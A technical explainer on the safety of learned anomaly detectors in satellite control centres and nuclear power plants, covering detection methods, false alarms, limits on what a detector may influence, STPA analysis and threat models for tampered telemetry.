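# Safety of anomaly detection in satellite health monitoring and power-plant control systems

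## What anomaly detection does in a satellite control centre and a power plant

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for measurements that do not fit a machine's normal behaviour. Satellite operators and power plants use it to find failing equipment, such as a worn bearing or an unresponsive sensor, early enough to act. An anomaly detector is a model that learns normal behaviour from past telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft or plant reports about its own condition, and flags readings that do not fit. Engineers do not have to give it examples of faults, of which they have few. Farber and Agarwal (2024), in *Continuous Online Monitoring for Process Anomaly Detection and Predictive Maintenance*, recommend the approach for plant systems with a limited failure history. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*,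 report that flying missions also produce relatively few anomalies.

Anomaly detection predates the current interest in machine learning. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, traces one commercial product line to the late 1980s, when the supplier Curtiss-Wright and Argonne National Laboratory tried a pattern-recognition algorithm on an experimental reactor, EBR-II. Computers at the time were not powerful enough to run the algorithm across a fleet of plants.

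### From the sensor to the operator

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns a satellite without using propellant. A sensor beside the wheel's bearing measures its temperature. The on-board computer samples the sensor, puts the number into a packet with readings from other equipment and, on many missions, holds the packet until the satellite is in contact with a ground station. At the control centre, software converts the number back into degrees, compares it with fixed limits and stores it in an archive with years of readings from what may be thousands of other channels. An engineer may see the reading on a graph the next morning or may never see it. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* that even an immediate check on the ground comes late, because packets arrive only during infrequent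 communication windows.

In a power plant, a feedwater pump forces water into the boiler or steam generator. A sensor on the pump's bearing housing measures vibration, and a cable carries the signal to a monitoring computer, which writes a value into the plant database at regular intervals. Maintenance engineers on site read the database, and so may a remote monitoring centre that watches several plants. The detector usually reads the same database and has no sensor of its own. The data arrive with little delay compared with satellite data. Unlike satellite operators, plant staff can also inspect the equipment in person.

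A limit alarm checks both readings before any learned model does. It is a fixed rule that fires when one measurement leaves a set range. *Innovating Space Operations with AI* (Policella, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes how mission control software applies such rules. A measurement can have a "soft" limit and a "hard" one, which is usually further out. Some missions add conditional limits, which apply only while another measurement has a certain value, for instance while a unit is in a particular mode.

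Limit alarms are easy to implement and explain, and nobody in either field proposes removing them. But each rule covers only one measurement, and somebody has to write it beforehand. A bearing at 38 °C can be well within its permitted range but much too hot for the wheel's speed. A conditional limit catches this only if an engineer foresaw the condition. Kotowski and colleagues found many satellite anomalies that show up only when several channels are read together.

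Scott Nedrow of Curtiss-Wright described a plant example to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 2026 (*Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring*, 2026). The meeting's slide set, which opens with Iyengar (2026), *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, gives the details. The oil temperature of a large bearing had risen by about 20 °F. The plant's control display showed oil pump "B" running, but the pump itself was not. Somebody had switched it on, it had tripped soon afterwards, and no alarm had followed. The temperature fell once staff started pump "A". A supplier chose this case to show its product at its best, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults are caught. But a limit on any single reading could easily miss a failure like this, since the status signal was wrong and only the oil temperature revealed the fault.

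### How a detector arrives at an alarm

Most detectors share one form. From past readings the model works out what a measurement ought to be at this moment, the expected value. The anomaly score is the gap between the reading and the expected value, so it is higher when the reading fits normal behaviour less well. An alarm follows when the score exceeds a threshold. With x for the reading, x̂ for the expected value and τ for the threshold, the rule is:

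score = |x − x̂|, and an alarm if score > τ.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of check can give different results. Years of telemetry from the reaction wheel show its bearing temperature rising with its speed, roughly as 20 °C plus 0.005 °C for every revolution per minute. Only one normal reading in a hundred has been more than 3 °C from that line, and the engineers set the anomaly detector's threshold at that distance. The limit alarm is set at 50 °C.

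| Wheel speed (rpm) | Temperature | Expected | Score | Limit alarm | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 41 °C | 40 °C | 1 | no | no |
| 2,000 | 38 °C | 30 °C | 8 | no | yes |
| 6,000 | 51 °C | 50 °C | 1 | yes | no |

At 2,000 rpm the bearing is 8 °C warmer than usual for that speed, and only the detector flags it. At 6,000 rpm the wheel is behaving as it always has, so the detector flags nothing, even though the bearing is above the temperature limit its designers set. The detector only measures how far the wheel departs from its usual behaviour. That behaviour can itself be unsafe, which is one reason to keep the limit alarm.

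The detector types differ mainly in how they obtain the expected value. The simplest type is statistical projection, usually principal component analysis (PCA). On a pump or a wheel, speed, temperature and motor current go up and down together, and PCA finds the few directions along which normal readings vary most. If x is now a list of readings, centred and scaled so that degrees and amperes are comparable, and the columns of a matrix P are those directions, the expected value is x̂ = PPᵀx, the nearest point that fits the usual relations between the readings. The score is the squared distance between the readings and the expected value, ‖x − x̂‖². In the wheel example there would be one direction, the line that links speed and temperature, and the score would grow with the distance from that line.

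Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, pairs PCA with a method of its own. *Anomaly Detection and Identification Using a Leave-One-Variable-Out Method* (Farber, Al Rashdan and Reese, 2023) presents this method for nuclear plants. It estimates each sensor's reading from the others in its group and scores the error. The worked example is a two-sensor version that predicts temperature from speed.

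A forecasting detector calculates a signal's expected value from recent data. The best-known one for satellites is Telemanom, which NASA engineers proposed. *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning* (De Canio, Semola and De Caro, 2025) describes how it works. A long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information forward along a sequence, takes in the last 250 samples from several channels and predicts the next 10 samples of one channel. The anomaly score is the mean absolute difference between the forecast and the actual signal. Another algorithm then sets a threshold that changes with the data. Forecasting suits signals that repeat regularly, such as a temperature that follows the orbit. It has difficulty with changes caused by commands from the ground, unless the model also receives those commands.

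Reconstruction works on a whole stretch of telemetry at once. The usual model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the stretch into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. Because the network is trained only on normal data, it should reconstruct normal data well and faults badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. But training doesn't force it to reconstruct faults badly, and a network with plenty of capacity may reproduce an abnormal signal accurately. PCA is the simplest case of the same idea, because an autoencoder restricted to linear operations finds the same few directions.

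All of these methods need normal data, which is not always available. Policella and colleagues tried autoencoders, among other techniques, on the atomic clocks that keep time at deep-space ground stations of the European Space Agency (ESA). The clocks had spent so much of the recorded period outside their specification that a model could not learn normal behaviour. The team instead used one predictive check, one check for broken trends and one comparison with the specified limits. These detected several past problems, including one that the clock engineers had not noticed at the time.

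### Two errors, and two moments at which data can mislead

A detector raises a false alarm when it flags a normal reading and misses a fault when it passes an abnormal one. The false-positive rate is the share of normal readings that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of abnormal readings that it flags. For a given model, raising the threshold lowers both rates. If the engineers in the example raise it from 3 °C to 6 °C, they will get fewer false alarms but miss a fault that warms the bearing by 5 °C.

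Even a low false-positive rate can create a lot of work. INL's software formed more than 1,000 groups of sensors from a nuclear plant's data. If each group were scored once an hour with a false-positive rate of 1% (an illustrative rate, not INL's figure), staff would have about 240 false alarms a day to deal with. A sensible operator therefore sets a false-alarm budget, the highest false-positive rate it will accept, before anyone tests the detector. Kotowski and colleagues consulted spacecraft engineers when making ESA's benchmark. The engineers agreed unanimously that the main fault of existing systems was too many false alarms, which cause engineers to lose trust in the systems and stop using them. They also wanted a yes or no answer because they could not work from an abstract score.

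Whether an alarm is false is less clear than the definition suggests. The flight control team considers a planned manoeuvre normal, but it looks highly unusual to a model that doesn't have the plan as input. The engineers agreed to tolerate an alarm the first time each kind of planned event occurs, but not after that. Power plants have a similar problem. Nedrow told the regulator that bad or unreliable instruments cause most of the alarms from Curtiss-Wright's software. The pump in such a case is healthy, so an operator who wants alarms only for equipment faults would call the alarm a nuisance, but operators who rely on the instrument will want to know about the problem.

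Someone may also cause errors deliberately, by altering the data or the model so that the detector gives a wrong result. This is called adversarial manipulation. During use, a changed reading alters the score directly. If the system receives 31 °C for a bearing that is actually at 38 °C, the score in the example drops from 8 to 1 and the system raises no alarm. During training, changed readings alter the expected value. If the archive had been full of hot-bearing data, the model might have learned to expect 36 °C at 2,000 rpm, and a true reading of 38 °C would then raise no alarm.

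Training-data contamination is the presence of abnormal or falsified readings in the data from which a detector learns. An attacker can cause it, but so can an old fault that nobody noticed. Kotowski and colleagues report that learned detectors found several genuine anomalies in ESA telemetry that were missing from the engineers' own reports, so archives believed to be clean contained abnormal readings. Drift, the gradual change in equipment or its use, causes a related problem. Even an accurate archive may no longer match the equipment's normal behaviour, for example because a bearing has worn since the readings were taken.

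### Monitoring, control and protection

An anomaly detector in a satellite control centre or power plant gives advice. It does not run the equipment or keep it safe in an emergency. Advice, control and emergency protection are easily confused because all three may depend on the same temperature or pressure.

On the satellite, control software reads the wheel's speed and continuously adjusts the motor to keep the spacecraft pointing correctly. Separate on-board functions, called fault protection, detect faults and respond, often by putting the spacecraft into safe mode, a reduced state that keeps power, temperature and communication secure. If the bearing overheats between ground contacts, fault protection may switch the wheel off and bring in a spare. The detector in the control centre cannot do this, however accurate it is, because it will not receive the telemetry until the next contact.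 It is useful in the weeks before the bearing overheats, when it can detect a slow rise in friction that might lead the flight control team to use the wheel less.

The plant divides the work in the same way. A control system varies the flow from the feedwater pump to hold the water level steady. If the level in the steam generators of a pressurised-water reactor falls to a safety limit, the protection system, which is separate from the normal control equipment, shuts the reactor down. The anomaly detector, which uses vibration readings from the database, might have alerted the maintenance department a month earlier that the pump needed a new bearing.

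The designers of an installation choose to keep the detector's alarm separate from automatic responses. Nothing in the detector's mathematics prevents someone from connecting the two. Kotowski and colleagues (2024) see a growing trend towards running detectors on board satellites, for faster alarms and more autonomous health monitoring.

Equipment-health monitoring also differs from network intrusion detection. An intrusion detection system examines operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, for signs of unauthorised activity, such as an unfamiliar device or a login at an odd hour. A health detector examines what the equipment reports about its physical state. A worn bearing leaves no trace in network traffic, and a false temperature in a correctly formed message from a legitimate computer may leave none either. But the false temperature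 might disagree with the wheel's speed and motor current, so some researchers train detectors on process readings specifically to catch cyberattacks. Farber and Al Rashdan's commercial description of INL's software, in *ALARM*, lists cybersecurity firms among the software's possible customers. Success at finding worn pumps is no evidence of success at finding intruders, who may try to make the readings look normal.

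### Who uses learned detectors, and for what

Satellite control centres still rely day to day on limit alarms, supplemented by stored patterns of known faults. Kotowski and colleagues report that thousands of engineers work this way and find the more complicated anomalies by hand. The same paper lists ESA, NASA, the French, German and Japanese space agencies, and Airbus as having researched, developed and tested more advanced systems. Testing often starts on a separate computer in the control room, partly because the engineers rarely have large computing facilities and partly to keep the data secure.

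ESA has gone furthest in publishing a plan. In 2021 a team of more than 70 specialists at ESOC, its operations centre in Darmstadt, drew up a roadmap for artificial intelligence in mission operations. It set out 14 intended applications in five areas, including satellite health monitoring, with the aim of operating twice as many missions by 2030. De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap*, report that ESA and its contractors had developed solutions for nine of the 14 by May 2025. Two more had just begun, and the last three awaited funding. The main obstacle was that the data sat in separate systems and each mission had its own peculiarities, so ESA had to widen the roadmap to include a common data layer.

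The health-monitoring product of this work is SMAI, a software suite that De Canio and colleagues describe as "operational as beta products" at ESOC and the German Space Operations Centre. According to Policella and colleagues, who built it, the user defines a "signature", a combination of events, commands and telemetry that marks either a known fault or normal operation. One signature might be an on-board reconfiguration that nobody commanded. SMAI searches new telemetry for matches and notifies the user by email or on screen. The learned parts have a smaller role. They match patterns from an example that the user supplies and suggest which other channels may be involved. Policella and colleagues chose this emphasis because most of the daily work concerns faults that the team has seen before. De Canio, Semola and De Caro, writing for the same conference, call forecasting the foundation of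 SMAI's anomaly detection. Both descriptions can be right if the first is about the current tool and the second about its future development. Still, SMAI is Europe's clearest case of operational use, and on the published evidence people write most of its definitions of what is abnormal, so it may be only partly an anomaly detector in the strict sense.

Another European product, CASTeC, uses machine learning to check telemetry within existing mission control software. ESA's *How to extend the lifespan of satellites and enabling cost efficiency* describes it as the result of a development programme with Italian companies. This is evidence that the tool exists, but it gives little indication of how many satellites depend on it.

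In nuclear power, INL's Automated Latent Anomaly Recognition Method (ALARM) is the best documented of the newer systems. It is designed to cover more of the plant than earlier model-based monitoring, which has tended to rely on experts to group the sensors and so has been limited to the most valuable systems. ALARM cleans the data, automatically forms overlapping groups of correlated sensors, fits the PCA and leave-one-variable-out models to each group, and then tracks the scores. On nuclear-plant data, the 1,000-odd groups covered more than 1,500 sensors. The models for four groups flagged a developing fault in a condenser, the equipment that turns exhaust steam back into water, without any information on the fault's type or location. Farber and Agarwal expect the score to climb while a problem develops and fall once maintenance has fixed it.

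A demonstration on one condenser does not establish a detection rate or a false-positive rate. INL told the regulator in 2026 that it had obtained real plant data through the Utility Service Alliance and from other utilities, and it offers ALARM under licence. None of this shows that a plant relies on ALARM day to day.

Commercial suppliers report wider use, but their figures need careful reading. Curtiss-Wright says the staff of its service review models, report changes and meet plant engineers. This is operational work, with a person between the alarm and any action. At the same meeting, Metroscope, another supplier, cited more than 80 plants worldwide, but that figure was for a diagnostic method that compares sensor data with a simulated plant. Learned anomaly detection is a separate module of its platform. Yun, Jiang and colleagues write in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection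 in Process Transients* that nuclear monitoring centres are "actively investigating and implementing" automated detection. They expect current methods to work best at stable full power, where nuclear plants spend most of their time and have collected most of their data.

In all these plant examples the detector helps somebody decide when to repair a machine, but that may change. US rules require nuclear plants to test certain safety-related components periodically, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is preparing for applications that would use continuous monitoring to meet such requirements. TerraPower, which is building a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and aims to start running it in 2030, told the May 2026 meeting that it could monitor all the plant's valves continuously, with maintenance engineers using the data to set repair dates. It hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one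 remote centre. The plan need not involve a learned model, because Iyengar, a branch chief at the regulator, defines advanced condition monitoring to include simple thresholds as well as machine learning. If it does involve one, a missed fault could cause more than an unplanned repair, because the plant could go on counting a degraded safety valve as fit for service.

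## Deciding what the detector is allowed to influence

A detector that misses four faults in ten can be a useful addition to a control room, but it is dangerous if somebody relies on it in place of an inspection. The hazard depends on what people or machines do after an alarm and what they stop doing when there is none. An operator therefore has to decide what the detector may influence before judging whether its detection rate and false-positive rate are good enough.

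With the same model, threshold and reading, the effect of an alarm depends on where it is sent. When the reaction wheel's bearing is 8 °C warmer than usual for its speed, an engineer who receives the alarm can look at the graph and check whether a manoeuvre was under way, whereas an on-board switch that receives it stops the wheel.

### Four levels of influence

The table gives typical consequences at each level, using a satellite's reaction wheel and a plant's pumps as examples.

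| Influence | Satellite, missed fault | Satellite, false alarm | Plant, missed fault | Plant, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | The team learns of the wear later, from a limit alarm or fault protection | An engineer loses an hour and trusts the next alarm less | The pump fails before anyone has planned a repair | A technician inspects a healthy pump |
| Replacement of a manual check or periodic test | Nobody reviews the friction trend any more, so wear continues unseen | The team does the review it had dropped | Staff count a standby pump as available when it would fail on demand | Staff run one extra test |
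| Change to operating limits or maintenance dates | The team keeps the wheel at high speed and shortens its life | The team restricts a healthy wheel and loses observing time | The overhaul date falls after the failure | Staff take apart a good pump and may damage it |
| Automatic action | The wheel seizes between ground contacts unless fault protection stops it | Software stops a healthy wheel, perhaps during a manoeuvre | The pump runs until it breaks or the protection system acts | A healthy feedwater pump trips and the reactor may shut down |

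If the detector only advises, a person can reject a false alarm. That safeguard doesn't work for a missed fault, because the person has nothing to review. It also depends on how people work. In the slide set that Iyengar opened in May 2026, Curtiss-Wright listed the problems of its own monitoring service as communication, not knowing what the plant was doing, a lack of follow-up and too little time.

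The harm from a false alarm rises unevenly from one level of influence to the next. If a detector has replaced a periodic test, a false alarm leads staff to run one test that they would have run anyway under the old schedule, so the operator can set a low threshold. A detector that can stop a feedwater pump needs a much lower limit on false alarms. An operator who moves a detector from one use to another should therefore set the threshold again, even if the model stays the same.

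The usual commercial reason for letting a detector do more than advise is to schedule maintenance. Argonne National Laboratory worked on feedwater pumps with a nuclear utility that wanted to calibrate sensors and overhaul pumps only when they needed it. Crews had been overhauling pumps that were still running within specification. Monitoring can save work in such a case, but it does so by lengthening the gaps between inspections, which gives any fault the detector misses more time to grow. In a 2026 review of a method for setting the monitoring intervals of electrical cables, NRC staff noted that no single monitoring technique suits every cable. A plant has to choose one that tracks the ageing of the cable's own materials and confirm the relationship by testing.

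Operating limits can also depend on software. Metroscope's slides from the May 2026 meeting show a reactor licensed for 100% power whose safety analysis assumes 102%. With more trustworthy measurements, a plant can apply to run somewhere between the two. The software that checks and reconciles these measurements need not be a learned anomaly detector, but if it accepts a faulty reading, the plant may be running closer to the analysed level than its operators believe, even if no equipment has broken.

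A detector can also gain influence without anyone deciding that it should. If the software raises no alarms for two years, an engineer may stop doing her monthly check. The detector has then replaced a manual check, although the documents still describe the detector as advisory.

### When monitoring replaces a scheduled test

Inservice testing of nuclear components is the clearest case of this change, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is preparing for it. The tests exist because many safety-related pumps and valves stand idle until an emergency. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the current rules for pumps. NRC regulations enforce a code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) that requires staff to test each pump in the programme every three months.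 They run the pump for at least two minutes under conditions as stable as the system allows. For example, they may adjust the flow until the pressure difference across the pump is close to a reference value, and then compare the flow with its own reference.

Such tests take labour and fall due whether or not the pump shows signs of wear. Advanced condition monitoring would instead judge the pump's state from continuous sensor data. The ASME code already has optional alternative rules for pumps, Code Case OMN-29, that allow a condition-monitoring programme. ASME has also issued a new standard for component testing, OM-2, and NRC staff are reviewing it and writing guidance. TerraPower intends to meet OM-2 at its Wyoming plant through continuous monitoring. Iyengar described NRC work on monitoring as an alternative to quarterly tests for check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction.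 The staff were still investigating methods and developing criteria to evaluate them.

The NRC's most detailed technical example concerns a reactor coolant pump, which circulates water through the reactor. A heat exchanger called the thermal barrier protects the pump's bearings from the hot coolant, and a leak there lets coolant into the separate cooling-water system. Godbole and colleagues had no suitable experimental data, so they used a full-plant simulator to model a leak growing from zero to 50 gallons per minute, at three power levels and three points in the fuel cycle. A neural network then estimated the leak rate from 53 variables.

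For leaks up to 5 gallons per minute, the network's average error was just under 0.02 gallons per minute. The simulator's own alarm goes off only above 50, and the study cites a limit of 10 for an identified leak in one reactor design. On these figures, the network would give early warning. But the errors grew when the leak rate changed quickly, and networks trained on the whole range up to 50 were less sensitive to small leaks. The published list of variables also includes an internal simulator flag for a thermal-barrier leak in one of the pumps, a signal that a real pump doesn't have. If the network received it, the accuracy figures are probably too favourable. The network was also trained on examples of the leak it was meant to detect, so it is not an anomaly detector in the strict sense, and its results are weak evidence of how well it would detect other kinds of damage.

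NRC staff and their contractors have also studied other equipment. *Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools* (Chen, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) covers the same pump and the heat pipes of proposed microreactors. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) covers another large circulating pump. These research reports carry a notice that they neither set nor change any NRC position. A plant that wants to alter its testing must still go through the normal regulatory process. NRC's *Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* describes one approach to inservice testing that the staff accept, in which the plant uses risk information to design the programme.

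Iyengar also presented a graded approach to how closely the regulator should examine a monitoring programme. It has four factors:

- how much the component matters to plant risk;
- whether the monitoring describes a condition, diagnoses it or predicts its course;
- what follows if the monitoring malfunctions or leads to a wrong action;
- how mature the technology is.

Only the last of these is about the technology alone, so the same model could receive light scrutiny on a pump that feeds a car-park sprinkler and heavy scrutiny on one that cools the reactor core.

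Even an "advisory" detector becomes safety-relevant when a plant drops a test because of it. Suppose a detector monitors a safety-related pump that staff also test every quarter. If the detector misses a fault that the test can reveal, staff will find the fault within three months. Now suppose the plant drops the tests because the detector has raised no alarm. The software still only displays a score, and an engineer still makes every decision, but the missed fault stays in a pump that the plant relies on and that may not work in an emergency.

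A simple calculation shows how good the detector would have to be. Assume that a fault can arise at any time and that a test always finds it. With a test every three months, a fault stays hidden for 1.5 months on average. Suppose the plant instead relies on a detector and keeps one test every T months. The detector finds a share d of faults at once, and the rest wait for the next test:

average hidden time = (1 − d) × T/2.

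With one test every 24 months, the detector has to find 87.5% of faults to keep the average time a fault goes undetected at the old 1.5 months. If it finds 60%, the average is 4.8 months, more than three times as long. These figures are only a guide, because real tests miss some faults and real detectors take time to find faults. The plant should still keep some test, because without one, a fault the detector misses remains until someone needs the pump, however long that takes.

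The relevant d is the detection rate for faults that the test would have found in that type of pump. This rate is hard to establish for an idle pump. Its bearing is cool, its vibration is zero and its motor draws no current, all of which is normal for a pump that is off, so the readings are almost no help in predicting whether it will start and deliver enough water. The ASME code reflects this distinction. It exempts a pump from separate testing if the pump runs often enough in service, provided that the plant can show that it ran under reference conditions and that staff assessed the required measurements. Continuous monitoring is therefore a more natural substitute for testing when a pump runs regularly than when it sits idle, and the NRC's worked example uses a pump that runs.

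### Detection on the ground and on board

The detector's location matters most for a satellite, where it affects both the delay and the chance that a person will review an alarm.

*Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) puts the delay of ground processing at seconds for satellites in low Earth orbit and hours for deep-space missions, not counting any wait for a ground contact. Limited bandwidth may also force the spacecraft to send only some of its readings, so those that show a brief anomaly may never reach the ground. An on-board detector avoids both problems. But engineers on the ground have larger computers, and they can check an alarm against years of archived telemetry and the manoeuvre plan before they send a command.

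The hardware on board is modest. Goetze and colleagues considered two computers. One, typical of a CubeSat (a small standardised satellite), had a 200 MHz processor and 16 MB of working memory. The other, from ESA's experimental satellite OPS-SAT, had two 800 MHz processor cores and 1 GB. The team trained three kinds of model on a small group of channels from one mission in ESA's benchmark, then tried more than 50 smaller versions of each kind and selected one that balanced prediction error against the number of calculations.

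| Method | Working memory, original → reduced | Anomalous events detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and threshold | 2,043 → 59 KB | 72.3% → 61.6% | 99.8% → 99.9% |
| Direct classification of telemetry | 1,606 → 122 KB | 36.9% → 16.9% | 95.3% → 91.1% |
| Classification of images made from telemetry | 8,193 → 1,024 KB | 43.1% → 32.3% | 50.2% → 99.1% |

The forecasting detector performed best. Its reduced version needs 0.36% of the CubeSat's memory, and nearly all its alarms were correct, but it missed 38% of the anomalous events. The original version missed 28% and would also have fitted, using about 12% of the memory. Mission designers with memory to spare might therefore choose a larger model than the one the team selected.

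These memory figures are estimates from a software profiler. The team did not measure response time or energy use, and named both as goals for later optimisation. The forecasting method also sets its threshold from batches of data, which takes computation beyond running the model. So the results make it plausible that a useful detector fits on a small satellite, but they do not show how quickly it would respond in orbit.

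Goetze and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to catching every anomaly. They argue that operators can accept missed anomalies because the spacecraft's own autonomy provides basic protection. This reasoning is sound as long as the detector only adds to fault protection. It would fail if a mission removed an on-board check to make room for the detector, or made a recovery action wait for the detector's alarm. The team proposes connecting detectors to autonomous recovery as future work, and anyone who does so will need to reconsider whether false alarms or missed anomalies matter more.

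A mission can run a detector on board without giving it control. The satellite could store full-rate readings around each alarm and send them first at the next contact. Engineers would then see the detail that the normal downlink leaves out, and a false alarm would use only some memory and transmission time. Fault protection would still have to handle any fault that destroys the wheel before the next contact.

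### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can show how an action could cause harm before anyone connects the detector to it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method on the view that accidents can result from poor control even when every component works as specified. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff are investigating its use for digital safety systems in nuclear plants.

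Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For every command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or let it last too long or end too soon. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do any of these.

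In one invented example, an on-board detector can make a satellite's software switch off a reaction wheel and start the spare. The loss to prevent is the end of the mission, and the hazardous state is a satellite that cannot point its solar panels or antenna. In a second invented example, a power-plant engineer is allowed to skip the quarterly test of a standby cooling pump if the detector has raised no alarm. The loss to prevent is damage to the reactor, and the hazardous state is a pump that staff wrongly believe is available.

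| How the action could be unsafe | Switch off the wheel and start the spare | Skip the pump's quarterly test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | The bearing is failing and the wheel keeps turning until it seizes | No hazard: the test goes ahead and costs some labour |
| Given when harmful | The wheel is healthy and the satellite is in the middle of a manoeuvre, or the spare is faulty | The pump has a fault that does not show while it is idle |
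| Wrong time or order | The wheel stops before the spare can take over | The engineer skips the first test after an overhaul, before any new data exist |
| Wrong duration | The software keeps a healthy wheel out of service and leaves no spare | The engineer goes on skipping tests after a sensor has failed |

The search for causes covers much more than the model's accuracy. On the satellite, a manoeuvre might raise the anomaly score because the detector does not receive the command schedule. A failed temperature sensor might look like a hot bearing. The detector might also be right about the wheel while the software has an outdated record of the spare's condition, in which case the satellite would lose pointing even with a perfect model.

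In the plant, the most likely cause is how the engineer interprets the absence of an alarm. It can mean that the pump is healthy, but also that the pump has not run, the sensor has stuck at its last value, or the monitoring computer stopped last month. The display may look the same in all of these cases.

Each cause suggests a requirement. The satellite's software should start the spare wheel and confirm that it works before stopping the first, and it should delay the exchange during a manoeuvre unless fault protection requires it. The plant should allow a test to be skipped only if the pump has run under reference conditions since the last test and the records show that the sensors worked throughout. If the pump has stood idle all quarter, the engineer has to run the test. The analysis doesn't estimate the probability of any of these events, so an operator still needs measured error rates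 to judge how often they might occur.

### The written statement of permitted use

The operator should write down the result as a short statement of permitted use and give it to everyone who receives the alarms. The statement can start with the items that Chen and colleagues identify first for a nuclear monitoring programme: the scope and reason for monitoring, the component's safety class, the kind of degradation, the objective and the measurements. These items describe what the detector monitors and why, so the statement also has to cover what people and machines may do with the output, as in this invented example for the standby pump.

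| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Equipment and safety class | Standby cooling pump B, safety-related |
| Faults covered | Bearing wear that raises vibration or temperature while the pump runs |
| Faults not covered | Failure to start, blocked suction, anything that shows only under full flow |
| Valid conditions | Pump running for at least ten minutes, all four sensors working |
| Permitted use | An alarm may lead the engineer to inspect the pump or bring a test forward |
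| Forbidden use | Nobody may skip, shorten or postpone a test because there is no alarm. No automatic system may use the score |
| Checks that must continue | Quarterly test, limit alarms, operator rounds |
| If the detector is unavailable | Display "no result" and continue the normal tests |
| Owner and review date | Pump system engineer, every 12 months and after any change to the pump, the model or the test schedule |

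A satellite team would add whether the detector runs on the ground or on board, which commands its output can trigger without a person, and how ground operators can switch that connection off.

The entry on checks that must continue needs particular attention because the people who change those checks may not be the people who run the detector. A maintenance planner might extend a pump's test interval to save money, assuming that the software is monitoring the pump, and the model's developers would have no reason to notice. The operator can prevent this by citing the statement in the test schedule, so that the planner has to ask the pump's engineer before changing the interval.

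## Tracing who could alter the data

The statement of permitted use specifies which actions an alarm, or the absence of one, can justify. If a plant is allowed to postpone a test because the detector has raised no alarm, anyone who can suppress the alarm can get the test postponed. The operator therefore needs a threat model, which lists who could tamper with the system, what access each person has and what harm they could do with it.

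### Following one reading to the alarm

The simplest way to build a threat model for a detector is to take one alarm and trace everything it depends on:

1. List the inputs. For the reaction wheel's bearing these are the temperature and the speed, but also the threshold and the model file, which stores what the model learned in training.
2. Follow each input from its origin to the alarm, and write down every place where something measures, converts, forwards or stores it.
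3. For each place, list everyone who can write to it, including suppliers, software accounts and automatic update services.
4. Ask whether anyone would notice a change. A useful answer names a second record and the person who compares the two.
5. Find out whether normal control, fault protection or the plant's protection system uses the same data.

It is easy to forget the threshold when tracing who could alter the data. In the earlier example, a bearing at 38 °C scores 8 against a threshold of 3, so someone who raises the threshold to 10 suppresses that alarm without changing any readings. The alarm message is also part of the path. ESA's SMAI software can notify its users by email, so a team that relies on those emails should put the mail server on its list.

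In step 4, the second record must come from a source that the same person could not also alter. Spacecraft engineers can compare a reading with a physical model of the satellite. But a model fed only with the compromised values may reproduce the false picture, according to *Spoofing* (2022), an entry in the catalogue of threats to spacecraft from The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation.

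Step 5 shows how far the harm could spread. Suppose someone changes the bearing temperature reading from 38 °C to 31 °C. If they change it in the control centre, the detector raises no alarm, but fault protection on the satellite still has the true value and can act if the bearing overheats. If they change it on board, before it reaches fault protection, both safeguards can fail.

### The path on a satellite

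The table follows the bearing temperature to a detector on the ground. The answers are illustrative, and each mission has to find its own.

| Point | Who can write to it | Would anyone notice a change? | Does control or fault protection use the same data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | The maker, before launch | Only if the value disagrees with speed and motor current | Yes, if fault protection reads this sensor |
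| On-board components | Any part or program that can send messages on the satellite's internal network | Not from the format of the message | Often |
| Radio link | Someone who can imitate the satellite's signal, if the ground station does not verify its origin | Perhaps, if readings from the next contact disagree | No, on-board functions use the reading before transmission |
| Ground software | Control-centre staff, the software's supplier, anyone with their passwords | Yes, if the team keeps the original packets and compares them | Not on board, but engineers choose commands from it |
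| Training archive | The same people, and data analysts | Unlikely, because few people reread old telemetry | No |
| Model file and threshold | The developers and whoever installs updates | Yes, if someone compares them with the approved version | No, unless an alarm triggers an automatic response |
| Supplier access | Component makers before launch, software suppliers throughout the mission | Only if the contract lets the operator inspect their work | Depends on the part |

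The on-board rows are the hardest to check, because after launch engineers have little but telemetry to go by. Manufacturers of small satellites also buy many parts without the source code. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) tested what a malicious part could do to the telemetry, using a NASA simulator of a small satellite and ground-control software. The simulated part had an unrelated job, but it could also impersonate the star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars.

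The part passed its integration tests and later replaced the star tracker's readings with false data. The false readings arrived in the correct format and at the expected rate of one a second. The ground software displayed them as genuine and gave no warning.

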